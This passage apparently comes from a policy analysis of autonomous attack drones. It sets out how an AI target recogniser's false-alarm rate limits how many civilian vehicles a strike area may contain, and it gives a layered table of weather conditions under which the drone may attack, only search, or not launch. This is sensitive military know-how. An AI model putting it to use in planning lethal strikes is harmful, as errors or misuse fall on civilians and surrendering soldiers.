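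A land weapon can approach this only by staying inside a carefully chosen area. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that chose and hit its own target but relied on a map drawn by people.

The weaker the evidence about the recogniser, the fewer civilian machines the area can contain. If a commander accepts an expected 0.05 wrong reports per mission, the area can contain five civilian machines when the rate of wrong reports is 1% per machine. At 18%, the limit is 0.28 of a machine, so the area can contain none. Keeping civilian machines out does not protect friendly troops or soldiers who are trying to surrender.

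### Layered limits

These measures work better together than alone. A layered envelope gives each set of conditions its own permission:

| Conditions | Permission |
|---|---|
| Tested farmland, rain up to 2 mm/h | attack under the example order |
| The same farmland under snow, in clear air | search; attack only if the operator identifies the vehicle without relying on the score and the drone crew finds no civilians |
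| Rain from 2 to 4 mm/h | search and report only |
| Fog or towns | no launch |

On the independent figures, allowing snow on these terms raises the share of cases in which an attack is possible from 29% to at most 39%. The recogniser may still miss vehicles over snow, so finding none does not show that the field is empty.

The snow row would replace the division commander's case-by-case waiver in the example order. Officers would set its terms before the fighting, so a crew under pressure would have less to negotiate. If snow trials later support the limits of 1% wrong reports and 10% missed targets, snow can move to the top row. If the trials show too many wrong reports, snow should go in the same row as heavier rain.
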